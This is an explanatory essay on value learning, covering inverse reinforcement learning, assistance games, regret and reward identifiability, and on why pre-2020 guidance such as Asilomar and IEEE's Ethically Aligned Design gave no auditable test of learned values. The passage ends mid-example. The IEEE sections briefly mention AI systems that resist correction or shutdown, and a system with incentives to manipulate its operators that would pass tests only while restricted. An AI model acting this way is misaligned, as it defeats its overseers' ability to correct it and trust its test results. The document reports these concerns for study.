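# Why value learning could not be stated as an auditable requirement before 2020

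## Value learning, inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback, and acts on it. The usual alternative is for a designer to write down an objective that the system pursues as written. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, a reference page on a forum about AI and rationality, credits the proposal to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) and describes a learner that weighs many possible sets of values by their likelihood.

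Two mathematical frameworks formalized value learning before 2020. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dating from 1998, infers a person's goals from a record of their behavior. An assistance game, dating from 2016, models a person and a machine acting in the same situation, with the machine working toward the person's goals while still learning what they are. A regulator who wanted AI systems to have learned the right values would most naturally have started with one of these frameworks.

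### Reward functions, policies and regret

Both frameworks take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states that the world can be in; a set of actions; a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; a reward function; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much future rewards count.

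A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into motorway traffic. A designer might give +1 to every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbour closer together near the junction, and −1 to every action that does the reverse. Those numbers leave out other aspects of a good merge, such as a safe gap to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to go back and tune them.

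A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. Its value is the total reward that it earns over time, with later rewards discounted, averaged over chance:

V(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The optimal policy π* is the one with the highest value. Regret is the value lost, by a given reward function, when an agent follows its own policy instead of the best one:

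regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Computing regret requires choosing a reward function, and behavior that has zero regret under one person's reward function may have high regret under another's.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for a good policy. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the reverse problem of finding the rewards from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for it.

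An IRL algorithm needs a record of an agent's behaviour, a model of the environment, and an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals. In the easiest case, the record is the agent's whole policy. More realistically, it is a finite set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. The model is an MDP without a reward function, and the classical assumption is that the agent acts optimally. The algorithm outputs an estimated reward function, the one that best explains the record.

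The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introductory article, explains how Ng and Russell's method for trajectories works. The designer first chooses some measurable features of a situation, such as a car's average speed, and supposes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ is a feature and each α is the weight that the agent gives it, so the task reduces to finding the weights. The algorithm begins with random weights and a random candidate policy. It estimates the value of the expert's behaviour and of the candidate, then picks new weights that make the expert's value exceed the candidate's by as much as possible. Next it finds the best policy for those new weights, adds it to the list of candidates, and repeats. After many rounds, the expert's behaviour scores well under the estimated weights and the other policies score worse.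 Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among them.

IRL recovers a reward function from behaviour instead of copying the behaviour directly. Ng and Russell's reason, quoted in The Gradient, is that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy is tied to the surroundings in which the agent learned it. If the road becomes more slippery, a copied list of steering movements may be useless, but the driver still prefers to stay on the road, and the machine can work out new movements from that preference. This also makes IRL attractive for a rule about values, because a regulator would care most about what a system does in situations that nobody has demonstrated, and a reward function at least implies which actions are better in those situations.

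The early uses of IRL had little to do with safety. Ng and Russell's abstract mentions acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and studying natural systems to find out what an animal or a person is optimising. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known success in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Good flying was sufficient evidence of success for that purpose, whether or not the 24 learned weights matched the operator's own.

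### How an assistance game differs

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that plain IRL has two flaws as a way to give machines the right goals. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. The paper corrects this by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task as if no robot were there. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it, and a person who wants help will slow down, explain, and show where the spare supplies are. The paper therefore models the person and the robot as players in one game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.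 The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the person acts. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though neither aim is written into the game. The paper named this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, uses the later name, assistance game.

### Why value learning looked like a route to safe AI

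The case for value learning begins with the fact that people have trouble writing objectives down. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015) distinguishes verification, which concerns whether a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which concerns whether a system that meets them might still behave in ways nobody wanted. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner with the objective of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, the best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. A proof that the robot maximises dirt collected would be correct but worthless, because the mistake is in the requirement.

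Russell and colleagues concluded that "it is not possible to verify the specification". A proof can show that a system meets a formal requirement, but there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" against which to check the requirement itself. The difficulty grows with the scope of the system. Their example is a utility function, a numerical statement of preferences, that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version is far beyond anyone's ability to write, and it would work badly because legislators write law for people who already share the background values needed to apply it sensibly. Giving the system rewards as it goes along doesn't solve the problem either, because a sufficiently capable system may learn to manipulate the reward signal. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the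 more general point that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and the program may fit its makers' intentions poorly.

If people cannot write the objective correctly, perhaps a machine can learn it. Russell and colleagues called for research on systems that acquire values while they run. They cautiously suggested that IRL "may offer a viable approach", and mentioned other methods too. Their document reached a wide audience as the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were bolder, ending their paper with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

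That hope made value learning a candidate for regulation. If the danger lies in machines with the wrong objective, and some kind of machine provably arrives at the right one, then a law might require machines of that kind. Russell and colleagues did not propose such a law, but the first item on their list of criteria for judging AI policies is "verifiability of compliance", so by their own standard a rule about learned values would need some way to tell who had obeyed it. Russell came closer to the regulatory idea in 2022, when he wrote that researchers must first agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, so that policy-makers have concrete guidance on what to regulate. That work was still to be done, which suggests that no such template was ready for a regulator in 2019.

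### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper contains an example small enough to work by hand. A person wants office supplies and can make two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches, and then has one turn alone. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. What the person wants comes down to a single number between 0 and 1, written θ (theta), which is the weight on paperclips; the weight on staples is 1 − θ. The reward for any batch is

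R = θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

The person knows θ and the robot does not.

To infer θ from the person's actions, the robot needs an assumption about how θ determines them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, then sees the person make two staples. Under the assumed policy, only values below 1/3 would produce that action, so the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Because the reward is linear in θ, the average reward of a batch equals its reward at the mean, and the robot does best to act as if θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75.

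The same arithmetic covers the other two things that the person might have done:

| The person makes | Robot's belief about θ | Mean θ | Expected reward: 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| 1 of each | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| 2 paperclips | 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

Suppose the person's θ is really 0.3. The robot's estimate of 1/6 is well off, but its 90 staples are still the best choice. They earn 63 by the person's own reward function, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 27 for the paperclips, so the robot's regret is zero.

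The robot can also go wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a person chooses her own two items to get the highest reward from them. She makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, and makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. If her θ is 0.48, she makes two staples. The robot applies a cut-off of 1/3 instead of her 1/2 and produces 90 staples, which are worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50, so the regret is 3.2. Anyone can calculate that figure here because the example states her θ.

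### The question

A regulator before 2020 might have wanted to allow the sale of an AI system only if it had learned the right values. An independent party could audit that requirement only if it came with a stated procedure, a reference standard (the accepted answer against which to compare a measurement) and a pass mark. The claim that nobody could have stated such a requirement can be read in two ways.

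On one reading, the obstacle was that research before 2020 offered no wording that a regulator could have put into a rule and that would have had a definite meaning for real people and machines. "The robot's regret, by the person's θ, shall not exceed 5" has a definite meaning in the paperclips and staples example, so this reading depends on whether "regret" and "θ" still mean anything outside that example.

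Even if a regulator could have stated the requirement, an auditor could not have checked whether a robot met it. The auditor would have had the robot and a record of what the person did, but no way to determine θ, the parameters of the person's reward function.

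## What an auditable requirement contains, and how documents before 2020 worded value alignment

The wording of an auditable requirement has to define the property being checked, a reference standard for the right answer, a measurement procedure, and a pass mark. It also has to let an independent auditor repeat the work and reach the same verdict.

Programmers build ordinary software from subroutines, small programs whose specifications fix the correct output for any input (Russell, 2019). Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is the square-root button on a calculator. For harder calculations, the specification usually includes an error bound, which sets how precise the answer must be. Suppose a square-root subroutine's specification requires the square of the output to be within 0.001 of the input. If an auditor enters 2 and gets 1.4142, the subroutine passes on that input, because the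 square of 1.4142 is 1.99996. An output of 1.41 would fail, because its square is 1.9881. The auditor doesn't need to know how the subroutine works, and any other auditor would get the same result.

The reference standard for a square root comes from mathematics, but in most regulated fields it comes from people. For example, a hypothetical rule for a program that screens photographs of the eye for disease might require it to flag at least 90% of the photographs that show disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 85% of those that don't (its specificity). The reference standard is the majority verdict of three specialists who grade each photograph without seeing the program's answer. An auditor collects 1,000 photographs, and the specialists find disease in 200 of them. The program passes both tests because it flags 184 of the 200 (92%) and clears 704 of the other 800 (88%).

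The specialists could be wrong about some photographs, but a reference standard can be imperfect as long as all parties have agreed to accept it and know how to obtain it. A regulator also has to decide before the test exactly what the pass mark requires. With only 200 diseased photographs, the margin of error around 92% is nearly four percentage points either way. The program therefore passes if the measured rate has to reach 90%, but fails if the rule requires 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%.

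| Condition | What the wording has to settle | Square-root subroutine | Eye-disease screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined object | The property under test | Accuracy of the output | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Reference standard | The accepted right answer | The input itself | Majority verdict of three specialists |
| Measurement procedure | How to obtain the result | Square the output and compare | Run the program on 1,000 graded photographs |
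| Pass mark | The result that is good enough | Error of at most 0.001 | At least 90% and 85% |
| Repeatability | Whether an independent party gets the same verdict | Anyone with a calculator can | Anyone with the photographs and the specialists' grades can |

### Rules about design, results and management

Regulators can meet these conditions with very different kinds of rule. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, note that scholars have usually framed the choice as one between technology-based and performance-based regulation. Technology-based regulation mandates specific technologies or behaviours, as when a law requires seat belts in every car. Performance-based regulation requires firms to achieve or avoid certain outcomes, as when a law limits the force on a dummy in a crash test and lets the manufacturer decide how to stay under the limit.

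A technology-based rule for value learning might be "the system shall infer its reward function from human behaviour by IRL". An auditor with access to the code and the training records could check this fairly directly, by looking for a known kind of algorithm. But compliance would be weak evidence that the system had learned the right values. The robot in the paperclips and staples example would have complied, and its choice could still leave the person 3.2 units of reward worse off.

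A performance-based rule would address that failure. For example, the rule "The system's regret, by the reward function of the person it serves, shall not exceed 5" would limit the harm done by wrong values, whatever method the developer used. Such a rule is difficult to apply because its reference standard is the person's own reward function.

Coglianese and Lazer studied management-based regulation, a less familiar kind in which the regulator directs firms to plan how they will reach a public goal but lets them choose their methods. Their cases came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They concluded that this approach can work well when firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble monitoring what they produce. The drawbacks are that the regulator has to intervene at several stages of production, and that people can disagree about what counts as good management.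 For value learning, such a rule might require a developer to record whose values it studied and how it resolved conflicts among them, instead of setting a requirement on the values themselves.

The requirement that a system must have learned the right values is performance-based, so a developer who followed every recommended step but built a system with the wrong values would not have met it. Much of the pre-2020 writing on value alignment combined an outcome of this kind with advice on design and management, and the advice is often easier to check than the outcome.

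### Two statements from January 2017

The best-known short statement of the outcome is the tenth of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published in 2017 after a conference in California. Under this principle, headed "Value Alignment", designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be assured that the systems' goals and behaviours match human values for as long as they operate.

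The principle covers goals as well as behaviours, so a system that behaves well for the wrong reasons would fall short of it. It also covers the system's whole working life, so a single test before sale would not be sufficient evidence. The word "assured" implies that somebody will receive evidence, but the principle doesn't specify who, what the evidence would be, or whose values count as human values. An auditor could not begin work from it, because two auditors could assess a system against different people's values and both follow the text. A one-sentence principle can hardly contain a test procedure, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what researchers could have written at greater length.

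Russell (2017) gave a more technical version in conference slides from the same month. He proposed that a robot's only objective should be to maximize the realization of human values, that it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and that human behaviour is the best source of information about them. He then presented inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a method for learning from that behaviour.

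A regulator could have turned part of Russell's proposal into a technology-based rule, because an auditor can inspect whether a system represents several possible reward functions, gives each a probability, and changes the probabilities when people act. But his three ideas include no comparable check on the outcome, so an auditor could not use them to detect a robot that began with proper uncertainty, observed a great deal of behaviour, and became confident in the wrong values.

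### IEEE's first draft

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) was the longest attempt of the period to turn value alignment into guidance. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, released it as a draft for public discussion, with more than a hundred contributors. One committee wrote a chapter on embedding values in autonomous systems, and another wrote one on the safety of future, highly capable AI.

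The committee on embedding values said designers should first identify the norms of the community that will use a system, then build those norms into it, and finally evaluate whether the system's norms fit the community's. Norms here are social or moral rules of conduct, such as rules for how a care robot should treat a patient's privacy. The committee considered a universal list of norms unrealistic, because communities differ and a self-driving car needs different norms from a hospital robot. It recommended that researchers from several disciplines study particular communities and tasks and document what they find.

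This gives an auditor much more to work with than "human values" does. A documented list of what the patients and nurses at a particular hospital expect from a ward robot could serve as a reference standard. The list would still need some way to handle conflicts between the many norms that apply to any system. IEEE's committee recommended giving priority to the values that the larger stakeholder groups share, even against the wishes of the manufacturer or the client, and writing down the reasons for the chosen order of priority. A third party could then refer to those reasons. But the committee accepted that the right order can change from one context to another and within one system over time, so an auditor would need to know which order applied when each action was taken.

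The chapter treats learning as one of several ways to put norms into a machine. In a top-down approach, designers write the norms as rules or principles. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns about human values from experience, somewhat as a child does. The committee also suggested that developers could question users directly, or model their responses, to keep up with changing values. Learning from experience and learning from users are both forms of value learning, but the committee's discussion of how to build norms into a system does not mention inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

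For the evaluation step, IEEE's committee preferred that machine norms be compatible with human norms rather than closely match them. It rejected as too simple the criterion that a machine should behave as people expect one another to behave. People may expect a machine to destroy itself to prevent harm to a human, but they don't expect the same of each other. Machines also need no norms for expressing emotions they don't have. Compatibility is a sensible criterion, but it is harder to measure, because an auditor can count the differences between two lists of norms more easily than decide which differences are acceptable.

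The committee listed further criteria, including people's approval of the system, their trust in it, how well it adapts to them, and how much they benefit from it. It recommended tests before and during deployment, ideally in places where people from the community can use the system safely, such as Japan's special zones for robot trials. An auditor could measure approval and trust with a questionnaire, but they are poor substitutes for right values, because a system with bad values and a pleasant manner might score well. In the same chapter, the committee cites research in which people willingly followed very strange requests from a robot, and warns that people tend to trust technology beyond its capabilities.

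### The missing method and the missing minimum

The last part of the 2016 chapter discusses evaluation by third parties, such as regulators and accident investigators. IEEE's committee reported that there was "no agreed-upon method, process, or standards" for certifying that a system adheres to desired human norms and values. Even the designers and programmers of machine learning systems could not guarantee that the finished product was aligned. Outsiders were in a worse position because they often could not see the training data or the details of the algorithm.

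This is direct evidence from the period, and it comes from people who wanted certification to be possible. It shows that in December 2016 there was no accepted test that a regulator could have required developers to pass. It doesn't show that nobody could have devised one. The lack of agreement might mean that several workable methods were competing, or that none existed.

The committee proposed that regulators work with users, developers and designers to define a minimum level of value alignment, and the means for a third party to check it, before systems could be deployed. This wording comes closer to an auditable requirement than any other in the draft, because it calls for a threshold and an independent check and makes deployment depend on both. But a minimum level requires a scale, and the committee did not supply one, so a regulator would have had no unit in which to state the minimum.

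In the meantime, the committee recommended that developers document their changes. It said the most traceable systems would carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which logs the system's behaviour to help investigators find the source of a fault. The committee also pointed to designs whose decisions are easier to inspect, such as a "consequence engine" that simulates the results of an agent's possible actions before the agent chooses one. An auditor could verify that a recorder is present and works. The recording would show what the system did and perhaps why, but the auditor would still need a separate standard to judge whether the system should have done it.

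The chapter on highly capable AI starts closer to the concerns of value learning. Its committee warned that a system with an incorrectly or imprecisely specified objective could behave in undesirable ways, and that the danger grows as systems become more capable. The committee recommended a list of further safety research to developers, including the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that introduced assistance games, but it did not turn the paper's mathematics into a requirement.

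Its recommendations concern how developers should work. They should test unsafe systems in secure environments, ensure that operators can shut a system down or modify it without resistance, and build tools that make its reasoning understandable. Organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts and decide in advance which events call for a special review, such as a system that dramatically outperforms expectations or resists correction. An auditor could check whether a board exists and when it met, and could test some of the technical goals, for example by having an operator press the off switch and observing what happens. None of these checks would measure whether the system has learned the right values.

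The committee also recommended that developers make powerful systems "safe by design". It gave the counterexample of a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and is prevented from doing so only by restrictions on its available actions. This condition would make any behavioural test harder to rely on, because such a system would pass a test that kept the restrictions in place.

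### The later versions

IEEE published a second version in December 2017, again organised as "Issues" and "Candidate Recommendations". Explore AI Ethics (2017), a website on AI ethics guidelines, reproduced a list of its issues, which still includes the lack of an independent review organisation and the use of black-box components, meaning software whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The chapter on highly capable AI had changed slightly. In 2016 its first issue described capability as the ability to "optimize more complex objective functions", while the 2017 wording refers to performing with greater autonomy across more domains. "Objective functions" was the only technical term in the 2016 heading that corresponded to a reward function.

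In 2019, after two drafts, IEEE published what it called the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. This edition includes the chapter on embedding values but not the one that dealt with wrongly specified objectives in advanced AI. According to the acknowledgements, that chapter and the work of two other committees were left out for "timing reasons". The omission matters because IEEE offered the edition as guidance for standards, certification, regulation and legislation.

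The chapter on embedding values had become more specific about evaluation. Its committee advised designers to choose criteria, such as agreement between humans and the machine on moral decisions, while they are still building a system. It said evaluators should then describe the behaviours that would satisfy the community's norms, preferably in a formal language. They should verify that the system behaves that way and validate the specification by checking that it matches the norms it is supposed to express. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had seen no formal standard for this validation. The IEEE committee proposed using the documented expectations of a particular community.

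The committee described two main methods of evaluation. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a system will always meet certain stated norms. It gives the strongest assurance, but it requires access to the system's decision-making and the reasons for each decision, and it works best when designers have written the norms in from the top down. For a system that has learned its norms from data, the committee suggested that a simpler method is sometimes suitable, which is to test how well the system performs in a set of scenarios. A "red team" could add scenarios designed to make the system break its norms.

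Scenario tests are the best reply to the claim that no auditable requirement was available. Suppose the regulator of care homes surveys residents and staff about 300 situations that a care robot might meet, and records which actions they find acceptable in each. The rule requires a robot to choose an acceptable action in at least 285 of the 300. This rule has a defined object (the robot's choices in those situations), a reference standard (the survey), a procedure (the test) and a pass mark (285), and another laboratory could repeat the whole exercise with the same robot. Nothing in it depends on science from after 2019, and a regulator could have assembled it from parts that the IEEE committee described.

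So the claim is too strong if it covers every rule that someone might call value alignment. The invented care-home rule is auditable because it replaces "the right values" with "acceptable actions in these 300 situations". This loses much of what made value learning attractive, because a robot with a fixed table of 300 answers would pass without having learned anything about what residents want. The score would also mean very little if the developer knew the situations in advance, so the regulator would have to keep the situations secret or draw new ones for every test.

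Even an honest perfect score supports only a limited conclusion. If the regulator draws 300 situations at random from everyday life in care homes and the robot makes no mistakes, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about 1%. That figure does not apply to a fire, a new kind of medical device, or a home in another country. IEEE's committee made the same point more generally, saying that tests that sample from the possible scenarios justify less confidence than methods that cover all of a system's allowed behaviour, and that an evaluator's verdict should reflect this. Ng and Russell had valued reward functions because they transfer to new surroundings, but the scenario test provides the least evidence about how the robot will behave there.

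The reference standard would also go out of date. The committee expected norms to change, and it wanted systems to keep up by watching trends in behaviour, responding to feedback, and asking the community for guidance when their uncertainty passed a critical threshold. It recommended consultation and, in some cases, human review before a system adopts new norms. That helps with oversight, but a robot that keeps learning after it passes a test becomes somewhat different from the one tested, so the regulator would still have to decide how much change calls for a new test.

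Documents also differed on whose values a system should learn. In an assistance game, the standard is the person's own reward function. Under the 2019 chapter, a care robot may adapt to how a patient wants a kitchen arranged, but it should refuse a user who wants it to insult certain social groups, because the norms of the larger community take precedence. A robot that inferred that user's reward function perfectly and acted on it would pass a test based on the user's regret but fail one based on community norms. A regulator would have to choose between these standards before calling a robot aligned.

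The committee sorted approaches to value learning into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. In one hybrid example, a symbolic "gateway" checks a learning system's choices before it acts. The committee judged that researchers had not yet settled which approaches were most suitable, and that no experimental system should leave the laboratory until it had passed tests or met certain criteria. The committee's survey of these approaches does not mention IRL.

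| Wording | Defined object | Reference standard | Measurement procedure | Pass mark | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 10 | Goals and behaviours, in general terms | "Human values", with no method for finding them | None | None | None |
| IEEE 2016, embedding values | Norms of a given community and task | Norms still to be documented by researchers | Criteria and kinds of test, no protocol | Left for regulators to define | Recommended, with no agreed method |
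| IEEE 2016, highly capable AI | Several safety properties | None for learned values | Left to research and review boards | None | Expert review, no common test |
| IEEE 2019, embedding values | Norms of a given community and task | Documented norms, updated over time | Proofs, scenario tests and red teams | None | Possible where evaluators have access |

Evaluators often lacked the access mentioned in the last row. IEEE's committee warned that they might be unable to see the training data, that a company might treat its algorithm as proprietary, and that opaque specifications might prevent even experts from confirming that a system works reliably. Scenario tests need only the finished system, so they avoid some of these problems more easily than a requirement about the system's goals does.

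### Russell on regulation in 2019

In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that there were no implementable recommendations to give governments on keeping control over AI systems, even though the World Economic Forum had identified nearly three hundred separate attempts to develop ethical principles for AI. He said a regulation such as "AI systems must be safe and controllable" would "carry no weight", because the terms did not yet have precise meanings and there was no widely known engineering method for ensuring safety and controllability.

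Of these reasons, imprecise terms are the greater obstacle to an audit, because they leave it unclear what the auditor should check. The lack of an engineering method is mainly a problem for the developer, who would not know how to comply. A regulator could still, in principle, set a clear test, and an auditor could apply it even if every existing product failed. Russell's remark about precise meanings is therefore the stronger evidence that the requirement could not be stated. It carries weight because he had helped to found IRL and assistance games, and he argues in the same book that they are the right direction for AI.

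Russell did not regard all AI regulation as premature. He noted that rules and standards were beginning to emerge on user privacy, data exchange and racial bias, and that a new Californian law forbade AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances. An auditor can check a rule like the Californian one by looking at what a program tells its users, without knowing what the users value or what the program's objective is.

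His hopes for a rule about control depended on future research. He thought that if mathematical analysis and useful products established the provably beneficial approach within a few years, it might become feasible to specify design templates that software must follow before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet. He compared this with the tests that applications must pass before Apple or Google will sell them. Companies could propose new templates if they also proved that the templates met the requirements for safety and controllability, which would by then be well defined. A template is a technology-based rule, and the proof is meant to connect it to an outcome, so an auditor who confirmed the design would not have to measure the outcome separately.

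There was some early evidence for this approach. Russell reported that his colleagues had formulated the encounter between a self-driving car and a human driver at a four-way stop as an assistance game. The car backed up slightly to show that it would not go first, which let the human driver proceed, although nobody had programmed it to do this. Russell acknowledged that the main theoretical results applied to a simplified and idealized setting, but said he believed they would hold in more realistic ones. The manoeuvre shows that the method can produce useful behaviour in traffic, which an auditor could judge by whether the cars collided or got stuck, without measuring what the driver wanted more generally.

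For a general requirement, the proof would need a premise about what people want. Russell defined beneficial machines as those whose actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives", and observed that these objectives are in people, not in the machines. By that definition, an auditor can't determine whether a machine is beneficial by inspecting the machine alone. The auditor would also need to know people's objectives, which Russell proposed learning from their choices.

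## Why behaviour does not single out one reward function

A person's choices are evidence about her reward function, but even a complete record of them usually fits many reward functions. This is true even if she never makes a mistake and the observer knows exactly how her surroundings work. Researchers treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the available observations single out one reward function or one class of equivalent ones. The basic mathematics has been settled since 2000. For an audit, the important questions are how much of the ambiguity is harmful and how much of that an auditor could have removed.

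### When a reward function fits a policy

Ng and Russell's paper of 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A reward function R fits a policy π if, for every action a,

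(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_π is a table of the probability of each next state when the agent follows the policy π, and P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of following π from each state, with later rewards discounted by γ. In words, the action the policy picks must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

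Suppose a woman is in either her kitchen or her garden, and can stay or switch at each step. She always goes to the garden and stays there. For this policy, the condition reduces to R(garden) ≥ R(kitchen). Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen satisfy it, but so do 100 and 0, −4 and −5, or 0 and 0.

The all-zero reward function satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment, because setting R to zero makes the left side zero. If every action earns the agent nothing, no action is better than another, so any behaviour is optimal. An IRL program could therefore fit any behaviour with a reward function under which the person wants nothing.

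Ng and Russell proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour, but these rules aren't evidence about the person. Two auditors who used different rules could report different values from the same record without either making an error.

### Trivial rewards, rescaling and too few environments

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes, one of which is the trivial reward function, which gives every state the same reward. No amount of observation can rule it out for a perfectly rational agent, so they require an algorithm to be right only about agents that prefer some states to others. An auditor could accept the same exception, since people whose values are worth learning have preferences. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2021, argues that the trivial reward has given the wrong impression that reward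 functions are never identifiable. In models where the agent's choices are partly random, an agent with a constant reward would tend to choose every action equally often, so a clear preference for one action is evidence against that reward.

The second cause is rescaling. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the agent's choices unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which express the same preferences in different units.

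Rescaling rewards doesn't change the choices they predict, but it can change whether a system meets a numerical limit. If a rule limits regret to 5, a developer could comply by dividing every reward by 100. The regulator would have to fix the units first, and Amin and Singh's convention of giving the worst state 0 and the best state 1 would be enough. That convention was available in 2016, so the problem of units alone was no reason to abandon such a rule.

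The last cause is that the observer has seen too few environments. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarded, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route to x allows. Both explanations predict the same movements in this maze. Moving the walls may reveal that the agent likes y, and a further maze may show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This kind of ambiguity matters most to an auditor, because the competing reward functions lead to different actions when the environment changes.

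### Potential shaping

Another kind of ambiguity arises when rewards can depend on the move from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it for a practical reason. Designers often give a learning system extra rewards along the way, such as points for approaching a goal, and some of these extras cause the system to learn the wrong behaviour. The paper describes a kind of extra reward that never does. The designer assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and then replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

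R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This preserves the optimal policies because the additions cancel over time. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. The same thing happens at every later step, and in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards apart from rescaling can make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment.

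A small example shows how differently two such reward functions can describe a person. A man can walk to work by a road that goes straight there or by a path that stops at a café, where he has breakfast. His discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the path itself has a reward of 0, breakfast 10 and the road 5. Taking the path is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in total, so he takes it. Giving the café a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0 produces a second reward function. The step along the path gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 and breakfast loses 10, so the path itself now has a reward of 9 and breakfast 0. The totals are still 9 and 5, so he still takes the path, even though he now loves the path itself rather than breakfast.

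The shaping formula causes no error here if the observer keeps all of it. The formula adds 9 to the path only because the path leads to the café, and an observer who writes down only "path: 9" loses that condition. If roadworks divert the path straight to the office, the man who loves breakfast will switch to the road (5 against 0), while the man who loves the path will stay on it (9 against 5). A robot that had learned the wrong description of either man would send him the wrong way.

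Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise by comparing the changes to a reward function that would not show up in a source of data with the changes that a given use can tolerate. If the robot only has to plan the same man's walk along the same streets, it does not need to know whether he values the path or the breakfast. The ambiguity does matter if the robot is required to have learned his values, because that requirement is meant to cover untested streets.

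### A change of menu

In the paperclips and staples example, one person might have a θ (the weight on paperclips) of 0.10 and another a θ of 0.40. If each picks the best of her own three options, both make two staples, so a robot watching them sees no difference. This doesn't matter for the robot's original options, because 90 staples are the best output for both people. They are worth 90 × 0.9 = 81 to the first and 90 × 0.6 = 54 to the second, while 50 of each item are worth 50 to either.

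Suppose the robot later gets a better machine that can make 60 of each.

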